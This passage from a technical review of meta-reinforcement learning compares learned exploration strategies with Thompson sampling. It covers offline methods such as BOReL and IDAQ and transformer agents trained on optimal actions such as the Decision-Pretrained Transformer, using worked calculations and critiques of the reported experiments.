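When the task changed after every episode, nothing the agent learned about it was useful later, and its score was close to zero. Memory was just as important. In the bandit, the score fell from 0.704 with 1,024 tokens of input to 0.547 with 64, and with 32 the agent did no better than chance. Frozen Lake has longer episodes, so cutting the input to 256 tokens was enough to reduce the score from 0.670 to 0.120. There was no Thompson sampling baseline for Frozen Lake.

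The bandit comparison depends on the information each method started with. Before each test, Rentschler and Roberts filled the agent's input with experience from random actions. They don't state whether the Thompson sampling baseline received the same data, or which prior it used. If the random actions came from the same task, the agent would have had a head start.

The baseline probably used a uniform prior and started with no data, judging by its score at $n=3$. If the arms' success rates are uniformly distributed and the agent has exactly three pulls, the first pull earns 0.5 on average under any rule. Thompson sampling with a uniform prior and no earlier data then averages 0.528 on the second pull and 0.552 on the third, for a score of 0.106. The baseline scored 0.092, which matches within its margin of error of 0.025.

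The best possible strategy repeats a success and abandons a failure. It earns 0.583 and 0.625 on the second and third pulls, for a score of 0.278. The trained agent's 0.325 is compatible with this, within a margin of error of 0.082. Dozens of unscored pulls of the same arms beforehand would have raised its score much further, so there is no sign that it had them. The comparison looks fair, but with so few pulls the best strategy is the greedy one. The trained agent's lead at $n=3$ comes from exploring less than Thompson sampling.

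### Exploration without regard for the future

Rentschler and Roberts expected exploration to disappear when they set $\gamma_{\text{episode}}$ to 0, since the agent then has no reason to learn anything for later episodes. The score fell from 0.670 to 0.408 in Frozen Lake but hardly changed in the bandit.

The proposed explanation is *pseudo-Thompson sampling*. An ordinary network trained on immediate rewards estimates the average reward of each arm. If its estimates also vary with irrelevant details of the history, they may resemble random draws from a posterior, and choosing the arm with the highest estimate would then resemble Thompson sampling. The evidence comes from running the agent repeatedly on the same arms with different random experience in its input. Its choices varied a great deal at first and became more consistent as it gathered data.

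A plain greedy agent could produce the same pattern, because different early results lead it to favour different arms and its choices agree more often as the data accumulate. It could also produce the same scores, since the greedy rule did at least as well as Thompson sampling in Duan and colleagues' results for every bandit with up to 100 pulls. A more decisive test would fix the numbers of successes and failures, vary only the order of the results, and compare how often the agent chose each arm with the posterior probability that the arm was best. Rentschler and Roberts describe the mechanism as unproven.

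Reward maximization can produce genuinely random exploration if the objective allows for retries. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, score a policy by the best of $M$ actions drawn from it, averaged over the agent's uncertainty. Suppose one of two arms is worth 1 and the other 0, and the first is the good one with probability 0.75. If the policy chooses the first arm with probability $p$ and $M=2$, its score is

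$$0.75\,[1-(1-p)^2]+0.25\,[1-p^2]=0.25+1.5p-p^2,$$

which is highest at $p=0.75$. That is exactly how often Thompson sampling would choose the arm, though with more arms the two rules generally differ. In ten-armed bandits, this objective led to regret comparable to Thompson sampling's over 1,000 pulls. The method still needs a posterior, or some substitute for one, and doesn't use meta-training.

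### Where training fails

Reward training can reinforce useful exploration only after the agent has tried it. Suppose an untrained agent faces the 100 doors and the sign from an earlier section, with two episodes per trial, and picks one of the 101 options at random in each episode. It reads the sign and then opens the right door in about one trial in 10,000, but it finds the reward by luck in about one in 50.

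Until the agent can use the sign's message, reading the sign wastes an episode, so training teaches the agent to avoid it. The agent then gets even fewer chances to learn what the message means. Training may therefore settle on opening doors and never discover the Bayes-optimal policy. One way to avoid this is to reward the agent for obtaining information during training, as DREAM does.

Exact Thompson sampling would also ignore the sign, but it doesn't have the same difficulty with rewards that are merely far away. Its planner can work out a 50-step route to a possible goal without having taken it before. An agent trained for reward has to discover such routes during meta-training, starting from nearly random actions, which would almost never lead it to the chest in a large deep-sea grid. The five-by-five grid is much easier, since some goals are only two steps from the start and even a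 poor policy reaches them often enough to improve.

Duan and colleagues saw the effects of rare rewards when they trained RL² to find a target in a maze from camera images. Each trial had two episodes in the same maze, so the agent could search in the first and go straight to the target in the second. Results varied greatly with the random initial weights. In the best run, the average successful path fell from 52 steps in the first episode to 39 in the second, but the agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. SNAIL improved from 50 steps to 35. Rentschler and Roberts found similar failures in Frozen Lake. Some agents never found the goal, some repeatedly walked into walls, and some stopped exploring after finding a goal early by chance.

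Learned agents can also do worse in trials longer than those they were trained on. Mikulik and colleagues' bandit agents still performed well on 30 pulls after training on 20, but RL²'s performance in the grid declined after the fourth episode. A change in the task distribution is a more serious problem, because the agent's weights encode the old distribution. Zintgraf and colleagues expect that variBAD's encoder would then infer the wrong belief, and that its policy would not act well on unfamiliar beliefs. A designer can adapt exact Thompson sampling by changing its prior, but would have to train a learned agent further on the new tasks.

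## Can an agent learn to explore better from recorded data alone?

Meta-training for reward lets an agent try its own behavior in thousands of tasks. This can be too expensive or too dangerous with real robots or patients, but records of earlier attempts may already exist. *Offline* meta-training uses only such records. Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar studied a demanding form of the problem in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, the 2021 conference version of the paper with the grid baseline described earlier. Their data are the complete training logs of ordinary agents that each learned a single task. In one example, each agent learned to walk to its own goal on a semicircle. The new agent has to search because it doesn't know where its goal is, but the trained agents in the logs never needed to search.

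### Adding beliefs to old logs

Their method, *BOReL* (Bayesian Offline Reinforcement Learning), builds on variBAD, whose policy receives a learned belief about the task. VariBAD trains its policy on fresh data from that same policy, which an offline agent can't collect. BOReL therefore uses off-policy learning instead, and works as follows.

1. An ordinary agent learns each training task, and the program saves everything it did.
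2. The program cuts each log into trials of $k$ consecutive episodes and trains variBAD's encoder and decoder on them.
3. It runs the encoder along each trial and replaces every recorded state $s_t$ with $s_t^+=(s_t,\mu_t,\Sigma_t)$, where $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the mean and variance of the belief at that step.
4. It trains a new agent on these altered records, using deep Q-learning for discrete actions and soft actor-critic for continuous ones.

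Dorfman and colleagues call the third step *state relabelling*. Suppose a log from the hidden-goal grid starts with two moves to the right, ending on (3, 1), which is empty. The original record contains only the cell, and relabelling adds the belief that the goal is in one of the 20 remaining candidates. Q-learning learns from single steps, so it can join parts of different logs into a search that no logged agent made.

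The rewards in the logs need no such change if one condition holds. In the Bayes-adaptive MDP, the reward is an average over the tasks that the agent still considers possible. Dorfman and colleagues prove that recorded rewards already have the right average,

$$\mathbb E[r_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t]=\mathbb E_{M\sim b_t}\big[R_M(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

when the same policy, which may depend on the history $h_t$, collected the data in every task. Here $b_t$ is the exact posterior.

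Training logs meet this condition only in a limited sense. The logged agents all used the same learning algorithm, which counts as one policy if the belief is updated over the whole log from its first step, but BOReL's belief resets at the start of every trial. By the end of training, an agent whose goal is at (4, 2) walks straight there and finds a reward every time. Someone who saw only these trials would conclude that walking to (4, 2) always earns a reward, although under the prior it does so in one task out of 21.

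### When several tasks look like one

A related problem affects the encoder. Suppose one log contains only trips to a reward at A, and another contains only trips to a reward at B. The logs could come from two tasks with one reward each, or from one task with rewards in both places. More data of this kind can't distinguish the two cases, so the encoder can't learn that finding no reward at A makes a reward at B more likely. Dorfman and colleagues call this *MDP ambiguity*.

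In their definition, the data are ambiguous if a single possible MDP $M$ and two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ could have produced the records from two different tasks $i$ and $j$:

$$P_{M_i,\pi_i}(s,a,r,s')=P_{M,\pi}(s,a,r,s')\quad\text{and}\quad P_{M_j,\pi_j}(s,a,r,s')=P_{M,\pi'}(s,a,r,s').$$

This cannot happen if, for every pair of tasks, both logs include the same state and action at which the tasks differ in reward or transitions. A single $M$ would then have to give two different results for the same action in the same state.

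Ambiguity is therefore unlikely when the reward at every step differs between tasks, as when each task requires a robot to run at a different speed, but likely when only a few places distinguish the tasks and each trained agent visits only the place for its own task. Online meta-training largely avoids the problem, because the agent can go to A in a task whose reward is at B.

The condition requires only that both logs have a nonzero chance of including such a place, which is too weak a test in practice. In the grid, the logged agents acted entirely at random at first and still took one action in ten at random at the end, so every log had some chance of including every goal cell. BOReL still did poorly there without a repair.

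### Two repairs

*Policy replaying* runs the trained agents in each other's tasks. For each task, the program repeatedly picks one of the trained policies at random and records its behavior. For example, the agent that learned to reach A also walks to A in tasks where A is empty.

Dorfman and colleagues prove that this removes the ambiguity, provided that each original policy sometimes reaches a place where its task differs from each of the others. Suppose task $i$'s policy reaches a place where tasks $i$ and $j$ differ, and we also run it in task $j$. If the tasks behave the same on the way, the policy reaches that place in task $j$ too, and both logs cover it. If it doesn't reach that place, the tasks must have behaved differently at some earlier step that both logs include, and that step distinguishes them.

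Policy replaying requires new data, so Dorfman and colleagues offer it as advice on how to collect data rather than as an offline method. If tasks differ only in their rewards, *reward relabelling* has the same effect without new data. The program takes a trip recorded in one task and recomputes its rewards under another task's reward function. For example, a trip that found the goal at (4, 2) can be rescored as though the goal were at (3, 5), and it then records a search that didn't find the goal.

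This requires the reward function of every training task, but the logs contain only the rewards at places the agents visited. Dorfman and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since designers usually write the reward function themselves. Dorfman's team chooses the other task at random. *Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports better results from favouring tasks for which a recorded trip is more useful, although its agents trained online.

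In the experiments, BOReL replaced half of each trial, either the first or the last $k/2$ episodes, with episodes from another task's log and recomputed the new episodes' rewards for the trial's own task. The paper's pseudo-code instead keeps the trial's own episodes and scores half of them for a different task, which would give a single trial two different goals. The description in the text is therefore the one to follow when rebuilding the method.

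Altering half the episodes lets the encoder tell the tasks apart, but it doesn't fully correct the rewards. Suppose the grid logs contained only direct trips to the goal. If the policy for every trip were chosen at random, a trip would end at the goal one time in 21, or about 5%, which is the correct rate. With half of each trial unaltered, the rate is ½ + ½ × 1/21, or about 52%. An agent trained on such data would be far too confident that the next cell it tries is the goal. That needn't ruin its search, because it must still move on whenever it finds nothing.

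### The seven domains

Dorfman and colleagues tested BOReL in seven domains and scored only the first few episodes in each new task, where good exploration matters most.

| Domain | What the agent doesn't know | Episodes scored × steps | Training tasks | Effect of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-by-five grid | Which cell is the goal | 4 × 15 | 21 | Large |
| Semi-circle | Where a point robot's goal is | 2 × 60 | 80 | Large |
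| Ant-Semi-circle | Where a four-legged robot's goal is | 2 × 200 | 80 | Large |
| Half-Cheetah-Vel | How fast to run | 2 × 200 | 100 | Small |
| Reacher-Image | Where a two-jointed arm's target is, seen in images | 2 × 100 | 50 | Small |
| Wind | Which way the wind pushes, and how hard | 1 × 25 | 40 | Small |
| Escape-Room | Where the opening in a round wall is | 2 × 60 | 60 | Large |

BOReL used reward relabelling in the first five domains and policy replaying in Wind and Escape-Room, where the transitions differ between tasks. As the theory predicts, these fixes mattered where trained agents visit separate places and did little where almost every step helps to identify the task.

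Dorfman and colleagues compared BOReL with exact Thompson sampling in the grid and with PEARL in the other six domains. PEARL trained online, so it could gather whatever data it needed. They also ran MBML, an offline method that infers the task and acts on that inference without planning to reduce uncertainty, in the domains where they could make it work. BOReL clearly outperformed these baselines. All results are averages over three training runs, and those for PEARL and MBML use their best performance during training, which favours them.

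The agents' paths explain the result. On the semicircle, BOReL's agent walked along the arc in the first episode until it found the goal, then went straight there in the second. In Escape-Room, an agent that hit the wall followed it to the opening. Without reward relabelling, the semicircle agent's belief placed the goal at the first point it reached on the arc, because nearly every trip in its data had ended in a reward.

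### What the comparison measures

Three of the domains hardly test exploration. In Half-Cheetah-Vel, the reward at each step depends on the gap between the robot's speed and the target speed, so a robot that starts from rest could work out the target from one reward. Reacher-Image gives the distance to the target at every step. In Wind, the next position equals the old position plus the action plus the wind, so a single step reveals the wind exactly.

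PEARL does badly in Wind because it keeps its first guess for the whole episode, and only that episode counts. Dorfman and colleagues expect that PEARL would match BOReL there if it updated its belief after every step, but they don't expect the change to help in the domains with rare rewards.

The semicircle is a better test. The arc has radius 1, the robot receives a reward within 0.2 of the goal, and it moves at most 0.1 per step in each coordinate. From the centre, it needs about 10 steps to reach one end of the arc and 28 more to walk round to the other, so a systematic search always succeeds within the 60 steps of the first episode. Exact Thompson sampling, which draws one point from the exact posterior and stays there, would find the goal only an estimated 12% of the time in the first episode and 24% of the time within two.

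PEARL's approximations are therefore not needed to explain why it lost on the semicircle. The timing of the draws also matters. No two points on the arc are more than 20 steps apart, so an exact agent that drew again whenever it found its point empty would have time for at least two more trips in the first episode, and for more if its draws lay close together. It would still waste steps crossing from side to side, but the gap would be smaller. Dorfman and colleagues assume one draw per episode when they state that an agent based on Thompson sampling never searches as theirs does.

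These domains also suit a planned search unusually well. They are deterministic, so one visit is enough to rule out a location. In the grid, the two semicircle domains and Escape-Room, the best strategy is to cover all the possible locations along a short route. Dorfman and colleagues chose domains of this kind because the best behaviour is easy to recognize. With noisy rewards, an agent might have to return to places it had already checked, and the results don't show whether BOReL could learn when to do so.

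The grid is the only domain with an exact baseline. Its training set probably contains every possible goal, since there are 21 training goals and 21 possible goals. The score therefore measures how well the agent searches among familiar goals, not how well it handles new ones.

### How much depends on the logs

Dorfman and colleagues varied the data in Ant-Semi-circle by changing where the logged agents started their episodes. They also tried training with *CQL* (conservative Q-learning), which lowers the estimated value of actions that the data don't support. Without it, an offline agent can overrate an action that isn't in the data, and it can't discover the mistake by trying the action. The table gives average returns with standard deviations.

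| Starting points in the logs | BOReL | BOReL with CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in a large region | 171.8 ± 7.0 | 176.0 ± 10.2 |
| Anywhere except on the semicircle | 102.8 ± 32.7 | 116.6 ± 19.9 |
| One fixed point | 99.2 ± 27.4 | 112.4 ± 31.3 |

Starting every episode from one fixed point reduced the return by 42%, and CQL recovered little of that loss. Nearly all of the loss appeared as soon as no episodes started on the semicircle. An agent that starts on the semicircle, away from its goal, may walk along part of it, and a search needs those steps. BOReL's best results therefore came from logs that already contained many parts of a search, though no logged agent had a reason to combine them. Even with the fixed starting point, the agents trained on these logs learned to look for the goal along the semicircle, although few if any of the recorded trips had followed it.

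The logged agents couldn't solve this task when only the goal gave a reward, so Dorfman and colleagues trained them with a reward that rose as they got closer to the goal, then replaced those rewards in the logs with the goal-only rewards. This replacement again requires a known reward function.

BOReL's off-policy training also let variBAD learn online from much less data without lowering its final performance. The online agents reached better final performance than the offline ones, and Dorfman and colleagues attribute the gap to the quality of the offline data.

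### An argument for Thompson sampling

BOReL changes the data so that the agent can learn from failed attempts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation*, consider an agent whose data contain no failures and whose designer doesn't know the reward functions. They argue that it should use Thompson sampling because this keeps it close to situations it trained on.

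Their example has $v$ tasks and $v$ actions. In task $i$, only action $i$ gives a reward, and the recorded agent always took that action. For any action $a$, the reward probabilities at the start of a new task are then

$$P_{\text{data}}(r=1\mid a)=1\qquad\text{but}\qquad P_{\text{new task}}(r=1\mid a)=\frac1v.$$

An agent that treats the data as representative predicts a total reward of $v$ over $v$ one-step episodes, but even the best strategy earns only $(v+1)/2$ on average. With 21 actions, the agent predicts 21 and the best possible average is 11. After its first failure, the agent also has a history unlike any in its training data, so neither its belief nor its policy is reliable. Wang and colleagues call this mismatch *transition-reward distribution shift*.

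They treat it as separate from MDP ambiguity, since an encoder may distinguish the recorded tasks perfectly without having been trained on any failed attempts. Both problems arise because the recorded behaviour depended on the task. If the same policy, or the same random mixture of policies, had collected the data in every task, the mismatch in rewards would disappear.

If a Thompson sampling agent draws the right task and follows the policy it learned for that task, the episode looks like the recorded ones. Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough offline data, some draw from the current belief produces such an episode with high probability. Most draws may still be wrong, so their method, *IDAQ*, filters the resulting episodes.

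1. The agent draws several tasks from its initial belief and tries the corresponding policies.
2. It sets a threshold from those episodes and updates its belief only on the ones that seem to resemble the training data.
3. It draws from the new belief, tries again, and keeps the new episode only if it passes the threshold.

Total reward worked best as the measure of resemblance. If the data come from fairly competent agents, an episode with a high total reward probably resembles those in the data.

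Wang and colleagues tested IDAQ on Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 families of robot-arm tasks, with scores scaled so that an expert's return is 1. IDAQ scored 0.73, compared with 0.53 for FOCAL, the same kind of agent without the filter. Two methods that received an expert's data from the new task scored at most 0.68. BOReL scored 0.04, but it ran without known reward functions and so couldn't do the relabelling it needs. Its low score shows how much BOReL depends on that information, but isn't a fair comparison of the two strategies.

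The argument is about reliability, not efficiency. After finding an empty cell in the hidden-goal grid, an agent should look elsewhere, but one that discards every failure may try the same cell again. If each episode tests one of 21 cells, such an agent needs 21 episodes on average, while exact Thompson sampling needs 11. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may reject useful episodes with low returns. The choice between the two methods depends on whether someone can supply realistic failures for the agent to learn from.

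### More recent results

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning*, used the same kind of training logs as BOReL. Their method, MetaSTAR, learns to predict how each task behaves, so its representation of the task depends less on which agent collected the data. They tested each agent both with recorded data from the new task and with data it gathered itself. These are the average returns for a point robot with rare rewards.

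| Method | With recorded data | With its own data |
|---|---|---|
| CSRO | 13 | 4 |
| FOCAL | 28 | 5 |
| UNICORN | 40 | 6 |
| CORRO | 38 | 10 |
| MetaSTAR | 42 | 21 |

UNICORN does almost as well as MetaSTAR when given good data, but it loses most of its return when it has to explore to collect its own, while MetaSTAR loses half. When rewards came at every step, the difference between recorded and self-collected data was often small. For example, a four-legged robot that had to find its direction earned 236 with recorded data and 230 with its own. Exploration is therefore still the main weakness when rewards are rare. MetaSTAR's policy acts on a single code for the task, as PEARL's does, so it has no direct measure of its own uncertainty. In separate tests of adaptation, MetaSTAR's return in the final episode was 36 for goals like those in training but only 7 for goals outside that range.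 Qian and colleagues did not compare MetaSTAR with BOReL or exact Thompson sampling.

Another approach needs no rewards at all. Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Behavioral Exploration*, train a model to imitate demonstrations while taking into account where the agent has already been. During training, the model also receives a number for how well the past states and the rest of the demonstration together cover the possible states. If $N(s)$ counts visits to state $s$ and $\lambda$ is a small constant, that number is

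$$\text{coverage}=\Big(\sum_s\frac1{N(s)+\lambda}\Big)^{-1}.$$

Suppose there are two places, $\lambda=1$, and the agent has visited the first place once and the second never. Returning to the first would give a coverage of 0.75, while going to the second would give 1. When the designer asks for high coverage, the model therefore favours things that a demonstrator might do but the agent hasn't yet tried.

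In a simulated kitchen and similar scenes, a robot arm had to complete one of two to seven possible tasks without being told which. Plain imitation needed two to three times as many attempts as the method. Remembering past attempts can't explain all of this difference. If every attempt succeeded at the task it aimed for, finding the right one of seven tasks would take seven attempts on average when choosing at random, and four when never repeating a task. Plain imitation must also have lost attempts by favouring some tasks over others or failing at them. On a real robot that had to touch two objects within five attempts, the method succeeded about 40% more often than plain imitation. However, it is designed to produce variety rather than reward, so it can't determine when further exploration is no longer worthwhile.

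*Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) reports that, in small grids, a model trained only on offline data can direct its own exploration in new environments. It needed far fewer episodes than Q-learning or UCB-VI, an optimistic method that learns a model of the environment. Neither baseline was trained on related tasks beforehand, so part of that advantage comes from what the model had already learned about such grids.

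## When does a transformer trained on optimal actions reproduce Thompson sampling?

BOReL and its relatives learn from recorded rewards. A designer who can solve every training task can instead train a network to predict a task's best action from some data from that task. This objective doesn't involve reward or exploration, but a network that learned it perfectly would carry out Thompson sampling. The networks in this section are *transformers*, the architecture behind current language models, which process a sequence of items and compute how they relate to one another. Their weights stay fixed in a new task, so they adapt only through the data in their input, which is a form of in-context learning.

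### Why imitation leads to posterior probabilities

Suppose the designer draws a task $M$ from the training distribution, collects data $D$ in it, and works out $a^*$, the optimal action in $M$. The network sees only $D$ and outputs a probability $m(a\mid D)$ for each action. Training minimizes the average of $-\log m(a^*\mid D)$. Different tasks can produce the same data, and over all the tasks that do, the average loss is

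$$-\sum_a P(a^*=a\mid D)\,\log m(a\mid D),$$

where $P$ is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives when the training distribution is the prior. The loss is smallest when $m$ equals $P$, because any other choice adds the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,m)$, which is never negative. The network's output is then the posterior probability that each action is optimal, and an agent that draws its action from this output follows Thompson's rule.

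In the first section's example, arm A has succeeded on four of six pulls and arm B on one of two. B is the better arm in a third of the tasks that produce these results, so a third of the labels are B. A network that gives B a probability of 1/3 has an average loss of 0.637. If it gives B only 0.1, the average loss rises to 0.838, because the penalty is large on the third of tasks labelled B.

Ortega and colleagues, who derived this result in 2019, point out that such an agent predicts experts optimally but is not necessarily Bayes-optimal. In the problem with 100 doors and a sign, reading the sign is never the labeled action, so the network won't learn to do it, however long it trains.

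### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to MDPs in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They call their network the *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* (DPT) and build each training example as follows.

1. They draw a task and collect a dataset $D$ of transitions in it, for instance by acting at random.
2. They pick a *query state* $s$ separately and label it with the action $a^*$ that is optimal there.
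3. They train the network to predict $a^*$ from $s$ and the first $j$ transitions of $D$, for every $j$, so that it learns to act on little data as well as on much.

In a new task, the agent starts with an empty dataset. At each step it samples an action from the network's output for the current state, and at the end of the episode it adds the new transitions to the dataset. If the agent instead has a fixed dataset and cannot explore, it takes the most probable action.

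The main theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, DPT and a PSRL agent whose prior is the training distribution produce the same distribution of states and actions in an episode, for any task and any earlier data. Every bound on PSRL's Bayesian regret therefore also holds for DPT. Lee and colleagues use the 2013 bound, but Goo and Hong's tighter one would also apply. If the new tasks come from a different distribution, and no task is more than $C$ times as likely as in training, the bound is multiplied by $C$.

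### What the equivalence assumes

One assumption is that the network's output equals the true conditional probability for every possible input. Standard statistical results show that the error shrinks as the number of training examples grows, but that error is averaged over the training distribution. The results therefore guarantee little about how the network responds to data that almost never appeared in training.

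As with BOReL's recorded rewards, whoever collected the data must also have had no privileged knowledge of the task. Suppose one arm succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the recorded agent knew which was which and pulled the better one nine times in ten. A network trained on these records treats a pull of A as strong evidence that A is better. In a new task, its own first pull may happen to be A, and fail. The correct posterior probability that A is better is now 0.4, but the network's output is

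$$\frac{0.9\times0.4}{0.9\times0.4+0.1\times0.6}\approx0.86,$$

so it will probably pull A again, having mistaken its own guess for an expert's advice. Ortega and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent in training choose its own actions and using the expert's only as labels. Lee and colleagues allow any method of collection that depends only on what it has observed so far, and prove that all such methods lead to the same network if they can produce the same datasets.

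The theorem also requires the network to see the states and actions of the current episode so far, which the description above left out. In the corridor with a reward at one unknown end, the label is "left" at every position in half the tasks and "right" at every position in the other half. A network that sees only the dataset and the current position therefore goes left or right at random at every step. It is in effect drawing a new guess each time, which takes the quadratic time described earlier, even though the dataset doesn't change until the episode ends.

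Now let the network also see the sequence $\xi=(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$, and train it on sequences whose actions all come from one task's optimal policy $\pi^*_M$. Its output then weights each task by

$$P(M\mid D,\xi)\propto P(M\mid D)\prod_{i=1}^{h-1}\pi^*_M(a_i\mid s_i).$$

After one step to the left, every task with its reward on the right has weight zero, because the optimal policy for that task would have gone right, so the agent keeps going left. Its earlier actions identify the guess it has been following, though they are not evidence about where the reward is.

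Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence for this version and test the simpler one, which they call a convenient approximation. In a bandit, an episode has only one step, so the two versions are identical.

### Bandits with and without hidden structure

In the simplest experiment, DPT trained on five-armed bandits with average rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and normal noise of standard deviation 0.3. On 200 new bandits with 500 pulls each, its regret matched that of Thompson sampling and that of UCB, an optimistic rule that pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. It also handled noise levels absent from training, and rewards of 0 or 1.

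The Thompson sampling baseline had a slightly wrong prior. It assumed a normal distribution with the right mean and variance, which assigns about 8% probability to average rewards below 0 or above 1. The data soon outweigh this error, so the comparison is still nearly fair.

A second experiment used ten arms whose average rewards all depended on the same two unknown numbers, so pulling one arm also gave information about the others. The training data came from a Thompson sampler that treated the arms as unrelated. DPT had much lower regret than this sampler and almost matched LinUCB, an optimistic method that is given the relationship between the arms.

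This result is consistent with the theorem. DPT's labels were the best arms, so the posterior it learned reflects the connection between the arms, which the sampler's prior left out. DPT outperformed the sampler because it came closer to Thompson sampling with the correct prior. Nobody had to write that prior down, which makes the method appealing in practice.

Lee and colleagues also deliberately broke the rule about privileged knowledge by training a second network on data that favoured the best arm. This network behaved more cautiously on fixed datasets, and it outperformed ordinary DPT when the new data also came partly from an expert.

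### The Dark Room

The *Dark Room* is a ten-by-ten version of the hidden-goal grid. The agent starts in a corner, has 100 steps per episode, and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends on the goal. Lee and colleagues trained DPT on 80 of the 100 possible goals and tested it on the other 20.

Given 100 random steps from a new task, DPT earned 61.5, while the random steps themselves had earned 1.1 on average. An agent that knew the goal would earn about 92, averaged over the whole grid, but many random walks never touch the goal, so DPT can't learn its location from them. When DPT explored for itself over 40 episodes, it reached a higher return than RL², though RL²'s return was measured at the end of the four episodes it had trained for. DPT also learned faster than RL² in a 3D room seen through a camera, where the goal was one of four coloured boxes.

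The experiments didn't include a Thompson sampling agent, although a list of 100 hypotheses would have been enough to run one exactly. We therefore can't tell from the results how close DPT came to PSRL, and the theorem gives two reasons to expect a difference.

The test goals were cells that had never held the goal in training. The exact posterior for the training tasks gives them zero probability, and the factor $C$ in the regret bound is infinite. DPT still found these goals, which a perfect fit to the training distribution doesn't explain.

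DPT also lacked the record of its earlier actions. Its training labels were actions that moved the agent up or down to the goal's row, then sideways. With no data, a perfectly trained network would go up with a probability equal to the share of possible goals in higher rows. If the goal could be in any cell, that probability is 90% in the bottom row and 10% in the ninth row from the bottom, so the agent would drift to the middle rows and stay around them. By calculation, it would reach the top row in about 12% of first episodes.

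This is not necessarily worse than PSRL. A PSRL agent draws a goal in the top row only 10% of the time. It walks to the drawn cell and stays there, and its route covers ten cells on average, including the start. The wandering agent keeps moving and may well test more cells. Redrawing could therefore even help in a small room with long episodes, but only a direct comparison would show whether it does.

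### Imitating a learning algorithm

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, treat DPT as one case of a more general rule. Whatever expert supplies the labels, a perfectly trained network learns the expert's average behaviour given what the network can see:

$$m(a\mid D,s)=\mathbb E\big[\text{Expert}(a\mid M,D_{\text{full}})\,\big|\,D,s\big],$$

where $D_{\text{full}}$ is the complete record, including what happened later. If the expert knows the task and always acts optimally, the average is Thompson sampling.

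In *Algorithm Distillation*, which Laskin and colleagues proposed in 2022, the expert is the learning algorithm that produced the data. An ordinary agent learns each training task from scratch, and a network learns to predict the agent's next action from the agent's history so far. Because the agent improves over its history, the network's actions in a new task improve too. The method needs no optimal-action labels, but the network copies the source algorithm, including any poor exploration. If UCB produced the histories, for example, the network learns UCB. This may explain why Algorithm Distillation did worse than DPT on random data in the Dark Room. It is trained to act somewhat better than the behavior in its data, whereas DPT is trained to predict the optimal action directly.

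Lin and colleagues also bound the cost of an imperfect fit. After training on $n$ records of $T$ steps each, the network's expected total reward differs from that of the algorithm it imitates by at most

$$c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal R}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right),$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $c$ is a constant, $\mathcal N$ measures how many different behaviours the network can represent, and $\varepsilon$ how far the best of them is from the target. The ratio $\mathcal R$ compares how likely the target algorithm and the data collector are to produce the same records, averaged over the target's own. If the collector picks among five arms at random and the target has settled on one, every further step multiplies the ratio by five, and a hundred such steps give about $10^{70}$. A simple remedy is to let the target algorithm produce part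 of the data. If it produces half, $\mathcal R$ can't exceed 2.

The bound is very loose as a practical guarantee. With 200 pulls and 100,000 records, $T^2/\sqrt n$ alone is 126, and the remaining factors easily raise the total above 200, which is the most an agent could lose with rewards between 0 and 1.

To reproduce Thompson sampling, a transformer must also be able to represent it. For bandits whose rewards depend linearly on known features, Lin and colleagues construct a transformer that approximates it closely, with a number of layers that grows roughly as $\sqrt T$. They give no such construction for PSRL, but they show that for small MDPs, a transformer with $2H+8$ layers can carry out a slightly randomized form of UCB-VI. That would be 38 layers in the five-by-five grid, where Lee and colleagues' networks had four. Lin and colleagues prove that their layer counts are sufficient but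 not that they are necessary, so a smaller network might be able to do the same.

In an experiment with five arms and rewards of 0 or 1, a network trained on optimal labels had about the same regret as Thompson sampling over 200 pulls. UCB did better than both. The network matched Thompson sampling despite its higher regret, which is good evidence that the network learned what the theory predicts from its labels. But Lin and colleagues also noticed in early trials that their networks did badly when the rewards shifted or the run was longer than in training.

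### Doing without optimal labels

Optimal labels require solving every training task, but approximate solutions can be enough. In the Dark Room, Lee and colleagues replaced the optimal labels with the actions of ordinary agents, each trained on one task for 1,000 episodes, and DPT did about as well.

A labeller that doesn't know the task can also work from the complete record. Lin and colleagues' analysis implies that it should then sample its labels from the posterior instead of using its best guess. Suppose that, given the full record, arm B always has a one-in-three chance of being best. A third of the sampled labels will be B, and the network will learn the correct probability. If the labeller always names the more probable arm instead, B never appears as a label and the network learns never to try it.

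Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, use the recorded actions themselves as labels and give the better ones more weight. Their loss for a recorded action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$-\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\eta\big)\,\log m(a\mid s,D),$$

where the *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is the extra reward that $a$ brings compared with the recorded agent's usual behaviour, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the weights favour good actions. A second transformer estimates the advantages. Dong and colleagues report that the resulting agent performs as well as Thompson sampling in bandits, and often as well as DPT in MDPs.

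It follows a different rule, however. Suppose the data leave two possibilities. With probability 2/3, arm A gives 0.2 more reward than B, and with probability 1/3, B gives 0.8 more than A. The recorded agent pulled both arms equally often. With exact advantages and $\eta=0.1$, a perfectly trained network would choose B 91% of the time, while Thompson sampling would choose it 33% of the time. The weights grow exponentially with the gap between the arms, while Thompson sampling depends only on which arm is better. In the theory behind the method, each weight is divided by a task-specific factor, which would lower B's share to 41%, but the training loss omits this factor. Favouring B is defensible here because it also has the higher expected reward.

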